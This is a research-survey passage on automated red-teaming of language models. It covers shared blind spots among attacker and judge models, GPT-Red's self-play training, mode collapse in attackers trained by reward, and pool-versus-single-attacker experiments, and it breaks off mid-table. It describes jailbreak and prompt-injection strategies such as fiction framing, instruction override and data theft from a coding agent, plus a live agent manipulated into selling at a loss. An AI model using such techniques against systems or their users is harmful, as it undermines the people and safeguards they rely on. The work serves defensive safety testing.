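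Measuring similarity fairly requires an adjustment for accuracy, because two good models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probability each model assigns to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. On questions with four options, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on about 81% of questions, while two that are each right half the time agree on 33%. In both cases CAPA is 0. If the two models with 90% accuracy instead agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is 0.46. Unlike some older measures, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a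 disagreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, and the researchers don't settle on a cause. Their models date from early 2025 or before, but more recent models also share errors. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one.

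### A different model or another run of the same one

These studies compare the errors models share with what would be expected if the models erred independently. For a tester, the alternative to adding a second model is running the first one again, which may repeat even more of the first model's mistakes than a second model would.

The chance that two models both err has the same form as the earlier covariance formula for two attackers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it with the models' error rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors, $\rho$:

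$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Chen gives realistic values for $\rho$. Among models of similar accuracy, errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the best one. If each answer is wrong 20% of the time, asking the same model twice leaves both answers wrong on 16.8% of questions. Asking two different models lowers that to 10.7%, even though their errors overlap.

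If the correlations stayed the same, the second model could be considerably weaker, wrong on about 42% of questions, before another answer from the first became more useful. The 42% figure is only an illustration, since a weaker model's errors may correlate differently.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models made numerical estimates, the correlation between errors was 0.91 for repeated answers from one model and 0.59 for answers from different models. With three answers per question, Chen found that a vote among different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than a vote among repeated answers from the best model. On a mathematics test where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

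Most of this benefit seems to come from using a different model, even one from the same developer. On Chen's harder test, the average correlation was 0.40 between models from the same developer and 0.38 between models from different ones. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open models using simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

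The drop was small because correlation affects only the formula's second term, which accounted for about half of the shared errors, while the models' own error rates affect both terms. So a tester choosing between a more accurate attacker and one from a different company should not assume that the difference in company matters more.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

A pool of many attackers depends on what *all* of them miss, and no study of pairs can measure that. Chen writes $\beta$ for the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. Whatever method a system uses to choose among the models' answers, its accuracy can't exceed $1-\beta$. The largest possible gain over the best single model is therefore

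$$P(\text{best model wrong})-\beta.$$

A small example shows why pairwise correlations don't determine $\beta$. Two pools each contain attackers A, B and C, and the target has four failures.

| | Who misses failure 1 | Who misses failure 2 | Who misses failure 3 | Who misses failure 4 | Missed by everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pool | A, B and C | A | B | C | 1 of 4 |
| Second pool | A and B | A and C | B and C | Nobody | 0 of 4 |

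In both pools, each attacker misses two failures and any two attackers share exactly one miss, so the miss rates and pairwise correlations are identical. But the first pool can find only three of the failures, while the second finds them all.

Chen measured $\beta$ directly. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 67 language models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 questions, a rate of 0.052. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 0.021. Its prediction was accurate for two language models but got worse as Chen added more, because a few questions remained that no language model answered correctly.

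GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gave the opposite result. Each of the 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models tested, although the best single model answered only 84.6% correctly.

Science may only look easier for a group of models because GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test. If 52 models each guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is less than one in a million. Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked the models to write their own answers. All the models failed on the same 10 questions, a rate of 0.127, although at least one model had answered each of those 10 correctly when given options. Programming problems also have no options to guess from, and 18 models all failed on the same 5 of 63.

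All of these rates are based on a handful of questions. For MATH-500, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.030 to 0.081. Some of the questions may also be faulty. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to a large multiple-choice test and found seven questions on which at least 36 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct.

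### Failures that every attacker misses

For a pool, $\beta$ is the share of the target's failures that every attacker misses, and $1-\beta$ is the highest coverage the pool can reach with those runs. Writing an attack is more like answering an open-ended question than a multiple-choice one, so the MATH-500 and free-response results are the better guide. On MATH-500, the best model was wrong on 16.4% of questions, and for about a third of those, every other model was wrong too. On the free-response science test, that share was roughly half.

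The ceiling also limits how large a pool is worth having. Suppose that all attackers miss the same 5% of failures and that each has an independent 20% chance of missing any other. One attacker misses 24% of the failures, two miss 8.8% and three miss 5.8%. Any number of further attackers like these would add less than one percentage point. A larger gain would require a person, or an attacker that can find some of the shared 5%.

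A red team can get closer to its best possible result than a question-answering system can, because a pool keeps every attacker's findings. A question-answering system has to pick one answer without knowing which is right, and the best method Chen trained to choose a model for each question achieved only 9% of the possible gain.

Chen compares 67 answers per question from the group with one from the best model. Repeated answers from the best model would close part of the 11-point gap on MATH-500, so the gap doesn't show how much a pool would gain over a single model given the same number of answers.

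Budgets also affect the ceiling. An attacker that misses a failure in one run may find it in the tenth, so $\beta$ can fall as the budget grows. A tester can estimate $\beta$ only from a list of known failures, which can contain errors. If the list includes a supposed flaw that nobody can exploit, it will look like a blind spot shared by every attacker.

### What agreement among judges is worth

Shared errors do more damage among judges, because a panel of judges relies on a majority. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

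Kohli measured how much independent information the panel provided with a formula from survey statistics. If $k$ votes have an average pairwise error correlation of $\bar\phi$, their average varies as much as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.18.$$

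With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Choosing judges from different developers didn't prevent correlated errors. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from two developers, and the correlation was highest between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more correlated and lowered $n_{\text{eff}}$ to 1.94.

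The effective number of votes is calculated from pairwise correlations, so it can't show how often the whole panel will be wrong. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and Kohli could count these only because people had labelled every item.

This weakens the earlier case for having a panel vote on reported failures. That case assumed three independent judges, whose majority vote cut the share of harmless results accepted from 5% to 0.7%. If the judges' mistaken acceptances had a correlation of 0.391, the majority would accept between 2.1% and 6.3%, depending on how the errors overlapped. In the example with 16 runs and 32 false reports, the vote would leave at least 13 false reports instead of about five, and in the worst case it would leave more than a single judge would. The correlation could well be different for judgements about attacks, which are often easier to check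 than the meaning of an ambiguous sentence.

The choice of judge can also favour certain attackers. Goel and colleagues found that language-model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. By the same reasoning, a judge built on the same model as an attacker might accept the attacker's mistaken reports of failures. Where possible, it is safer to confirm a failure with a fixed rule, such as checking whether the target sent the money.

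Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It uses pairs of claims where exactly one must be true. For example, a tester could ask two judges, in separate questions, whether the target revealed the password and whether it kept the password secret. If both judges say yes to both questions, they have made the same mistake. The judges' rate of shared errors is at least as high as the rate at which this happens.

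In experiments with models' written answers, the researchers found that this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, after they adjusted for a tendency to say yes. The check can't detect an error if both judges wrongly say that the target revealed the password and consistently deny that it kept the secret. Detecting that error requires a person or some other outside evidence.

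### From test answers to attacks

None of these studies shows that models share blind spots when they act as attackers. Most test questions have one correct answer, whereas an attacker can often reach the same failure by several routes. So two models that get the same chemistry question wrong might still break a target in different ways. An attacker also receives feedback and tries again, which could help it get past a mistaken first idea.

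Attackers could also be more alike than the tests suggest. Models from different developers may have learned the same published attacks, and feedback from the same target could steer them towards the same weak point. In Chen's experiment, just removing the answer options raised the share of questions that no model answered correctly from zero to one in eight, so it is risky to extrapolate from the tests in either direction.

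It is also unclear which differences between models a tester should look for. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how much structure 38 models' answers to everyday prompts shared by compressing two models' answers together. Models whose answers shared less structure also shared slightly fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Differences in the meaning of their answers didn't predict shared wrong answers once the analysis accounted for structure.

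Tieman and Markou then used the measure to pick groups of five models. Under a majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar ability. But the number of questions that all five models got wrong, which is what would matter to a pool, fell by only 0.39 per 100. They leave agents that use tools to future work, so even this small benefit may not carry over to attackers. A tester can get more direct evidence by recording which failures each attacker finds on the same target, as HoF-Bench does for security flaws.

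## The single strong attacker: its gains and its loss of variety

Since models from different developers seem to share many blind spots, a tester might reasonably spend the whole budget on one strong attacker. Against a well-defended target, that attacker may be the only one that finds any failures. But the usual way to strengthen an attacker is to reward it for success, which tends to reduce the variety of its attacks.

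### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They fine-tuned 22 open models to stop refusing harmful tasks, then had them attack 29 targets, including some leading commercial models of early 2025. The attackers used four published jailbreaking methods and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

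The team measured general capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. Scores on subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted success better than scores on science and engineering, perhaps because jailbreaking depends partly on persuasion.

For each target, the researchers also recorded the highest success rate that any attacker achieved. This rate fell slowly as targets became more capable, then steeply once they overtook the strongest attacker. For a single target, the team modelled the success rate $p$ as

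$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the capability gap, meaning how far the attacker's score is above or below the target's. The result is an S-shaped curve. Five attackers at equally spaced levels of capability might succeed 98%, 88%, 50%, 12% and 2% of the time.

A pool drawn entirely from the bottom of that curve has few successes to combine, and it may have none, like the three weaker Gemini models against Gemini 4 Argon. But a pool's success rate can exceed that of its best member. If ten weak attackers each got the target to comply with one of the 50 requests, the pool would succeed on between one and ten requests, depending on how much the attackers' successes overlapped.

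General capability is also only a rough guide to skill at attacking. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to attack the much more capable GPT-4.1. Training raised its success rate on a set of harmful requests from 15.8% to 72.5% with a single message, and from 27.5% to 90.0% with a conversation. Removing a model's refusals without teaching it to attack helped far less. A version of Llama-3.1-8B altered in this way succeeded on only 14.1% with a single message. Testers should therefore judge an attacker's strength by its results against the target, not by its benchmark scores.

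### What GPT-Red gained from training

OpenAI applied the same idea on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and its targets learn from each other. The attacker earned a reward when its attack worked and obeyed the rules, and the target earned one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Once a target had learned to resist an attack, the attacker had to find a different one to keep earning rewards.

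This happened in smaller trial runs. The attacker's success rate dipped when the target learned to block a class of attack, then recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker used simple attempts to override the target's instructions early on and moved to more elaborate attacks later, such as text that imitates the target's own reasoning. Later versions of the attacker did better against nearly every version of the target.

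The team compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. When GPT-5.5 could write only one attack and couldn't test it, it did about as well on average as the human competitors. It did much better when it could test its attacks on the target, and GPT-Red did better still.

A second comparison shows the benefit of the extra strength more clearly. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. Both used the same software, which let them choose the order of the tasks and apply what they learned from one to the next. Over three runs each, they made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept succeeding. Several copies of GPT-5.5 would presumably have stalled at about the same point, although the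 team didn't test this.

GPT-Red also worked against a live system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item, order a new item and offer it at a loss, and cancel another customer's order.

These results measure how often attacks worked or how many tasks had a successful attack, but not how many different weaknesses GPT-Red exploited. That number matters because Wallace and colleagues hope one varied attacker can replace many specialised ones.

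### Why a reward for success favours repetition

*Mode collapse* occurs when a trained attacker narrows to a few techniques that already work. It can occur without any flaw in the training, because repeating those techniques is the best strategy for an attacker rewarded only for success.

Suppose an attacker knows two tricks. Trick X works 60% of the time and trick Y works 50% of the time. If the attacker uses X for a share $x$ of its attempts, its expected success rate is

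$$0.6\,x+0.5\,(1-x),$$

which is highest when $x=1$. The attacker earns the most by abandoning Y, even though Y works half the time.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method for these attackers, moves it in that direction step by step:

1. The attacker writes a group of attacks for one goal, and a judge gives each a reward $r_i$, which in the simplest version is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
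2. The method compares each attack with the rest of its group by calculating its *advantage*,
$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$
where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation.
3. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
4. The attacker writes the next group, which now contains more of whatever worked best.

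Here is the average advantage of each trick as X becomes more common, assuming large groups:

| Share of attempts that use X | Average success rate | Average advantage of X | Average advantage of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 75% | 57.5% | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| 90% | 59.0% | +0.02 | −0.18 |
| 99% | 59.9% | +0.002 | −0.20 |

Y works as often in the last row as in the first, but the method penalises it more because the other attacks in its group have improved. Chance can also start the process when two tricks are equally good. The one that happens to win more often in an early group becomes more common, and the attacker then gets more practice at it.

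The loss can be large for a tester who counts distinct failures. Suppose tricks X and Y expose different failures. Ten attempts with X will almost certainly find one failure but can't find the other. Five attempts with each find 1.96 failures on average, although the expected success rate is only 55%.

Many versions of GRPO include a penalty for moving too far from the untrained model, which should slow the narrowing. The attackers in the following experiments narrowed despite such a penalty.

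### Varying the words does not restore the strategies

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft call their method AdvGRPO. During training, their attackers settled on a few ways of presenting a request. One 14-billion-parameter attacker almost always claimed to be writing a thriller or crime novel, whatever the harmful request was.

They tried two remedies, both of which act on the attacker's choice of words. The first, adapted from PISmith, rewards unpredictability in the opening few words or word fragments, where the attacker usually commits to a strategy. The second, called OPEFO, adjusts how much each word or fragment counts in training, with the aim of keeping overall unpredictability steady. The team trained three otherwise identical attackers and had each write eight attacks per request:

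| | No remedy | Reward for unpredictability | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability of word choice (entropy) | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied wording) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance (higher means more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The reward for unpredictability improved both diversity scores but lowered the success rate by about ten points. When the researchers read the attacks, they found that the attacker had sometimes replaced the thriller with a documentary or a training course, but was still hiding the request inside a harmless fictional or professional project. The reward was also hard to tune, since a somewhat larger one made the attacker's text incoherent. OPEFO barely changed anything.

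Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward causes the collapse, because it favours whatever presentation works reliably and gives the attacker no reason to look for another. They suggest rewarding differences in strategy or giving it different instructions during training.

The attacker's narrow range may also have weakened the targets trained against it. One of these targets and one trained by a rival method, AdvGame, each complied with 4.7% of requests on the HarmBench benchmark. On a collection of role-play jailbreaks shared online, the first target complied with 24.0% and the AdvGame target with 10.3%. The two training methods differ in other ways, so the attacker's narrow range is only one possible explanation.

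### How much variety the attacker loses

In November 2026, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* reproduced the narrowing with other models, using the *Attack Diversity Retention* (ADR) ratio. If $d_b(u)$ is the mean embedding distance between the attacks on goal $b$ after $u$ training updates, then

$$\text{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that spread.

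The attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, earned a reward only for success. The target, Phi-4-mini, trained against it. After 24 updates to the attacker and 12 to the target, three separate runs gave very similar results for diversity:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR after a partial correction for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
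| First-attempt success after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |

These success rates are for attacks on an untrained copy of the target. The correction matters because the attacks grew longer during training, and longer attacks on the same goal tend to have closer embeddings. ADR rose to 1.41 in the first run and 1.66 in the second before falling, so the narrowing didn't begin at once. Training ended partly because of the budget, after all three runs had shown a clear decline, so the final figures may slightly favor the hypothesis.

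An automatic labeller sorted the successful attacks into seven broad families. The next table shows approximate counts, calculated from the labeller's percentages, for the first and last three rounds of attacks in each run. Each column covers 13,824 attempts.

| Family | Early successes | Late successes |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting the request as fiction or a hypothetical | 78 | 3,549 |
| Asking for the content in another format | 288 | 882 |
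| Overriding earlier instructions | 91 | 432 |
| Building a harmless-looking context | 56 | 623 |
| Role play | 21 | 124 |
| Disguising the words | 3 | 6 |
| Claiming authority | 4 | Almost none |
| Total | 541 | 5,616 |

Fiction and hypotheticals rose from 14% of successes to 63%, a clear narrowing. But the late attacker succeeded about ten times as often overall, so it had more successes in every family except claims of authority. A tester with thousands of attempts would have lost little variety at this very coarse level, while one with only a handful might have seen a single family.

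The result again depends on whether the tester counts harms or techniques. Before training, the attacker broke only four to six of the 26 test goals with eight attempts per goal. After training, it broke all 26 in every run with the same number of attempts. The trained attacker thus caused far more kinds of harm, although its methods were more alike.

### Tracing the cause to the reward

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested six possible causes of this narrowing. The target may have kept learning to block attacks, leaving the attacker with fewer that worked. Some attacks may succeed more often than others, and the reward may reinforce them. The selection of training examples may have been unrepresentative, a few very large updates may have caused the narrowing, or the diversity measure may have been misleading.

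Tava compared the original arrangement with one in which the target never learned and another in which the attacker learned at half speed:

| | ADR after 12 updates | ADR after 24 updates | Share of attacks that succeeded after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target also learns | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Target never learns | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Attacker learns at half speed | 0.995 | 0.71 | 53% |

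The attacker lost variety sooner against the fixed target, so the collapse doesn't require a learning target, and a learning target may delay it. An attacker that learned more slowly also collapsed later, but it was less successful. The training examples closely resembled the full set from which the system drew them, which rules out the fourth explanation. Attack length accounted for part of the fall in ADR.

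The strongest evidence suggests that the reward caused the loss of variety. At all 72 updates in the three earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than the attacker's output as a whole. New attacks that closely resembled an earlier success also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other new attacks.

By the end of the run with a learning target, 83% to 88% of attacks began with the same four words. In the last six updates, attacks with this opening worked 62% of the time and the rest 52%. A little earlier, attacks with the opening had an average advantage near zero, while the others averaged between −0.12 and −0.18. This resembles the example with tricks X and Y, where an alternative that works half the time still becomes less common.

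The evidence is still indirect. Tava ran each arrangement only once, and the ADR values of the first two differed by 0.16 while their designs were still identical. Tava also didn't measure whether rewarding an attack made it more likely afterwards, or test a different reward. Testing a different reward would be the most useful experiment, since the other evidence shows that the reward is a plausible cause but not that changing it would fix the problem.

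### Training against many targets

Wallace and colleagues had seen the same problem in early trials with a single target, where the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Their remedy was to train it against many targets, ideally ones that resist different types of attack.

A small example shows why this could work. Suppose trick X succeeds 60% of the time against one target and 10% against another, while trick Y does the reverse. An attacker that always uses X succeeds 35% of the time on average. One that first finds out which target it faces and then picks the better trick succeeds 60% of the time, so the reward now favours knowing both tricks.

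The team trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed targets and tried the attacks it had found for each target on the other eight. These attacks often failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to exploit weaknesses specific to individual targets.

But this is variety *between* targets. A tester usually has one target, and the reward still favours using the best trick against it every time. The team reports that GPT-Red also produces varied attacks in a single setting, but they judged this by reading examples and give no count of techniques or diversity score. They may well be right, but it is harder to be confident about this than about GPT-Red's success rate.

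### Rewarding novelty

A more direct approach is to pay the attacker for trying something new. Beutel and colleagues had the attacker write a series of attacks for each goal and gave each new attack $p_T$ the reward

$$R_{\text{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\,\text{sim}\big(\phi(p_t),\phi(p_T)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is an embedding with the part that reflects the goal removed. An attack therefore scores badly if it resembles even one earlier attempt in style. The team multiplied this by the reward for success, so an attack earned little if it failed or repeated an old idea. They also penalised length because attackers had learned to look different by adding arbitrary text.

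Their 2024 results on jailbreaks show the trade-off:

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Attack diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Earlier novelty method ("curiosity") | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Beutel and colleagues' full method | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method recovered much of the lost variety but lowered success by 17 points. The variety scores need some caution, since the curiosity method's attacks looked fairly uniform to the researchers despite scoring better. The attackers were also supposed to pursue many specific goals, but those trained over several steps achieved their assigned goal only about 3% of the time and mostly drew out whatever a general safety classifier would flag.

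NVIDIA's *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026) instead uses instructions to create much of the variety in its attacks. For each type of harm, a large model writes up to 100 specific examples and 20 ways to disguise a request, and the attacker receives different combinations of these. Training raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B from 34% to 85% on the types of harm used in training and from 21% to 29% on new types. Another trained version reached 38% on new types. Successful attacks were only slightly less varied than before training.

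Adding a novelty reward had mixed results. In one set-up, it made successful attacks more varied than the untrained model's and improved success on new types of harm, but slightly reduced it on familiar ones. In another, which used the settings that had worked best without the novelty reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded. The team ran each set-up only once, so the collapse might have been due to chance or tuning.

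Another weakness of this novelty reward is that it compares each attack with a fixed set of attacks written by the untrained model, so the attacker can keep earning it by repeating one unusual trick. Beutel and colleagues reduce the reward for repetition by comparing each attack with the attacker's own earlier attempts, and PIPETTE does so by regularly rebuilding its dictionary.

### Keeping an archive of different attacks

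*Quality-diversity search* stops different tricks from competing with each other. The tester first divides attacks into cells by features such as strategy and length. The system then changes an existing attack, tries the result on the target and scores it. It keeps the new attack if its cell is empty or it scores higher than the attack already there. Tricks X and Y would both survive, because each competes only with attacks in its own cell.

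Rainbow Teaming brought this approach to language models in 2024, but it scored near zero for diversity in the OpenRT tests, so an archive doesn't guarantee variety in practice. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, used a version that combines ready-made parts. Its archive has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six text encodings and six length ranges. With 30 attacks per generation and up to 30 generations, the system filled 36 cells, or 16.7%.

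A cell can be filled without the target failing, because the system stores the first attack it tries in an empty cell even if the target refuses. It filled cells for Claude 3.5 Sonnet without once getting that model to comply. The judge was also crude, looking for phrases typical of refusals and misjudging about 12% of a sample of 50 replies. The request was a generic placeholder, and Mitra didn't run another kind of attacker for comparison.

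The search did reveal useful differences between targets, which an attacker that stopped at the first successful trick would have missed. GPT-4o-mini complied with some encoded hypotheticals but refused direct requests, while Gemini 2.0 Flash complied with some encoded direct requests.

The main limitation is that someone has to choose the archive's cells in advance. The archive can stop an attacker from dropping role play, but it won't lead the attacker to a class of attack that those cells can't represent.

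### How much of a pool's variety one attacker can supply

Steering seems the easiest of these remedies to apply. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red was easy to direct with examples or general advice about strategy, and NVIDIA's attacker tended to follow the disguise it was given. A tester could run one strong model several times, with a different strategy each time, and get something close to a pool whose members share a base model. These runs would be stronger than a pool of weaker models, but they would cover only the strategies that a person or model has listed.

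Training can also provide variety. In the run with a learning target, after eight updates, Tava's attacker could already break 92% of the goals within eight attempts, and its ADR was still 1.1. Saving an early version and running it beside the final one would take little extra effort. Separate training runs can also end differently. In the replication, one run finished with 79% of its successes in a single family, while another had four families with at least 17% each.

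Neither approach adds knowledge that the base model lacks. If a model can't find a certain kind of weakness, new instructions may not help, and its early versions probably can't find it either. A different model might, but this is far from certain because models share many errors.

GPT-Red's training also limits the kinds of attack it tries. It always places its attack in a single tool response or a small set of files, and it was trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't show GPT-Red is better than people in every respect, since people may think of new scenarios or classes of attack that it doesn't try.

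Some evidence suggests that GPT-Red covers much of what people find. GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted every human-written attack in the competition's collection. But reused attacks from a large public competition also rarely work against recent Gemini models, so GPT-5.6's resistance may be due more to the age of the attacks than to GPT-Red's range.

GPT-Red now succeeds against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts on the competition scenarios. This could mean that few failures remain, or that the remaining ones are mostly of kinds GPT-Red can't find. It's hard to tell which by running GPT-Red more. Under the earlier condition for choosing a second attacker, adding a different one is easiest to justify at this point, because it needs only a small chance of finding what GPT-Red almost always misses.

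## Experiments that compare pools with single attackers

A search of one production codebase appears to favour a pool. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* tested 24 configurations, each a language model with its own agent software, on the code of a gateway that passes requests to language models. Each configuration ran twice, and the 48 runs together found 265 confirmed root causes of security flaws. The best configuration, which used GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.AI, found 160 of these (60.4%). Of the 265, 38 (14.3%) were each found by only one configuration, and the study concludes that full coverage comes from combining models.

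But this compares 48 runs with two, so it doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. Repetition alone had a large effect. GLM-5.3 averaged 121 root causes per run but found 160 across its two runs, because each run found many that the other missed.

### What the 24 configurations found in two runs

The researchers counted flaws carefully. The flaws weren't public when the scans ran, so no model could recall them from a published report. Each model first reviewed its own findings and discarded those it no longer believed. The researchers then merged reports of the same flaw, had a model from another family review each new one, and required a working demonstration.

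An appendix gives the number of root causes in each run and the overlap between a configuration's two runs. With the published cost per finding, that is enough to work out what the two runs found together and roughly what they cost. Here are some of the configurations:

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | In both runs | In either run | Cost of both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 160 | $210 |
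| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 130 | $23 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 108 | 84 | 62 | 130 | $71 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77 | 110 | 58 | 129 | $9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 101 | 89 | 70 | 120 | $165 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 48 | 105 | $205 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 23 | Under $1 |

A second run of GLM-5.3 added 39 root causes on average, so another model has to add more than 39 to be the better second choice. GPT-5.6 Luna finds about 105 per run, so it would add more than 39 if a GLM-5.3 run had already found less than 63% of them. One GLM-5.3 run contains about 68% of what another GLM-5.3 run finds, and it would contain about 46% of Luna's findings if the two models' successes were unrelated. Luna is therefore the better second run unless it overlaps with GLM-5.3 almost as much as two GLM-5.3 runs overlap with each other. Luna is probably better, but this is a guess because the study doesn't report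 the overlap between any two models.

It is much harder to estimate how many flaws 48 runs of GLM-5.3 would have found. If GLM-5.3 can find only some of the flaws, and finds each of those equally easily, its two runs imply that it would level off at about 178, far below the pool's 265. If instead its chance of finding a flaw varies smoothly across all 265, from almost zero to almost one, a beta distribution fitted to the same two runs predicts about 250. Both assumptions fit the data, but under the first the other 23 configurations were needed to find many of the flaws, while under the second more runs of GLM-5.3 would have found most of what they added.

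GLM-5.3 missed 105 of the study's root causes. At least 67 of those were each found by two or more other configurations, so they weren't just one model's lucky finds. But the pool was highly redundant. By the published counts, each root cause was found by about eight of the 24 configurations on average, and removing one configuration would lose an average of fewer than two root causes.

Some of the flaws GLM-5.3 appeared to miss were ones it had found and then wrongly discarded. The researchers checked the reports that models had discarded and found that GLM-5.3 had kept only about 87% of the real security flaws and ordinary bugs it had found. A better review step could recover some of those it discarded without a second attacker.

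All 48 runs cost about $2,600, compared with $210 for GLM-5.3's two runs. Neither figure includes the shared work of merging and checking reports. GLM-5.3-Flash found 129 root causes in two runs for about $9. A tester with $210 could run it around 45 times, but nobody knows whether that would find more than two runs of GLM-5.3 or a mixture of cheap models. These costs are rough because some are actual charges and others are estimates. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash was free during the test, so its figure uses the later list price.

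Better instructions are another way to spend the same budget. GLM-5.1 found 30.5 root causes per run with a minimal prompt and 71.5 with a detailed one. The cost per run also rose, from about $13 to $71, so a fair comparison is one run with the detailed prompt against about five with the minimal one.

Some of the repeated runs also differed in setup. Two Claude models used different reasoning settings in their two runs, and Qwen 3.8 used a different tool-calling method in each of its runs. Since the models also ran in different agent software, the results can't show how much of the variety came from the models themselves.

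### Equal time against a language-model agent

In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) gave a pool and a single attacker the same amount of time. They adapted Go-Explore, a search algorithm that keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. The target was a GPT-4o-mini agent with tools for files, email, web pages and shell commands. Some of the files it could read contained planted instructions.

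A detector flagged suspicious behaviour. A flagged case counted as a verified attack only if planted text led directly to a dangerous action and the action succeeded. Between 70% and 90% of flagged cases were false alarms. The main comparison gave each side 180 seconds:

| Attackers | Flagged cases | Verified attacks | Types of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One enhanced agent | 26 | 5 | 1 |
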